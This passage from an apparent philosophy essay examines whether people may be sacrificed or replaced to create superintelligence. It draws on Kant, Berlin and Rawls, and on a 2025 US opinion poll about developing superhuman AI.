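It can be acceptable to ask people to make sacrifices for a future they will not share, but that depends on the kind of sacrifice. Many medieval masons knew they would never see their cathedrals finished. They still earned wages, could take pride in their carving, and often shared the faith that the building expressed, so the work passed Herzen's test. If a bishop had chained villagers to the scaffolding instead, he would have wronged them by treating them that way, even if they had been just as useful to the cathedral.

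A mother who works nights to put her daughter through medical school is a means, perhaps an indispensable one, to her daughter's career. But nobody thinks she stops mattering once she has paid the last fee. She may also choose to give her daughter a kidney, but a hospital may not take one without her consent.

These examples also bear on the debt to the past that Minsky and Kulveit disagree about. Some philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that people owe it to their predecessors and contemporaries not to deliberately destroy the practices on which their long-term projects depend. The masons built for future congregations, so machines that replaced humanity would not honour the debt even if they kept the roof in perfect repair.

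The consequentialist reply is stronger when the stakes are extreme. Kant thought it was always wrong to treat someone merely as a means, but many people think it would be permissible to use one person without her consent to save a million from a nuclear attack. They might say there is always a strong reason against using someone this way, which saving enough lives can outweigh. A defender of the stage claim will then ask why 10<sup>32</sup> lives would not be enough if a million are.

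On a person-affecting view, the two cases differ because the million people already exist. Someone who holds the total view won't accept that answer, but the nuclear example also stipulates that the sacrifice is necessary and will work. Nobody who proposes to sacrifice people for superintelligence knows either of those things.

Kant's and Berlin's objections therefore concern what people may do, not how useful humanity is. Humans may be the only beings who could build a superintelligence, which would give them enormous instrumental value. It would still be wrong to force them to build it, just as a rare blood type makes a donor more useful but does not give doctors a right to her blood.

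### Do people want superintelligence?

If using people is acceptable when they agree to it, we need to know whether they agree. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports one of the more detailed polls, an online survey of 2,000 US adults held between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

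| Should superhuman AI be developed? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No, never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Yes, through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the results and emphasises that 64% chose one of the first two answers. The same share supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute is an advocacy group that favours strict regulation, but the description seems fairly balanced. The 64% combines two quite different opinions, though, since fewer than a third of respondents ruled the technology out for good.

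The poll is weak evidence about whether people would accept being replaced. Respondents rated six benefits as reasons to develop superhuman AI, including scientific progress (which 67% called a good reason), abundance (66%) and space exploration (56%), but the AI's own well-being was not among them. They also rated six risks as reasons not to develop it. Of the respondents, 66% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason and 23% called it a bad one. Counting that 23% as successionists would be a mistake, because between 22% and 24% also called each of the other five risks, including loss of control and concentrated power, a bad reason. Many of them probably doubted the risks or misread the question.

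Opinion may also have changed since then. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) reports that US adults have mixed views about what AI will mean. But it covers AI in general and people's willingness to engage with the science, so it doesn't show whether they have become more favourable to superintelligence.

### What could a majority authorise?

Suppose a later poll found that 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence. Their government could then reasonably fund safety research, license laboratories and accept some risk on everyone's behalf. Governments already let aeroplanes fly over people who never agreed to it, and a society that needed unanimous consent for every risk could hardly do anything. But the risks from aeroplanes are small, most people share the benefits, and the government can ground the planes if something goes wrong, whereas nobody could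 reverse human extinction.

A majority also couldn't consent to death or replacement on behalf of the other 36%. Passengers on a ship may vote to change course, but not to throw someone overboard. And American voters are only a small part of the people a superintelligence would affect. Sutton's wish for a voluntary change is therefore demanding. Individuals can decide to have no children, or to merge with a machine if that becomes possible, but they can't make those choices for their neighbours.

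Even people who vote in favour may not have given the consent that matters. Someone who votes to build an AI that cures cancer hasn't thereby agreed to let it take humanity's place. Desperation can also undermine consent. In an example philosophers discuss, a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it, but many people think he still treats her merely as a means. The same worry would arise if people who had lost their jobs to AI voted for succession because it was the only way to get an income.

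A unanimous vote of adults would not be enough either, because young children can't vote and many of them would still be alive when the machines took over. Rawls thinks that even a proper democratic decision is open to challenge if it seriously wrongs future generations, because the people it injures are not there to object.
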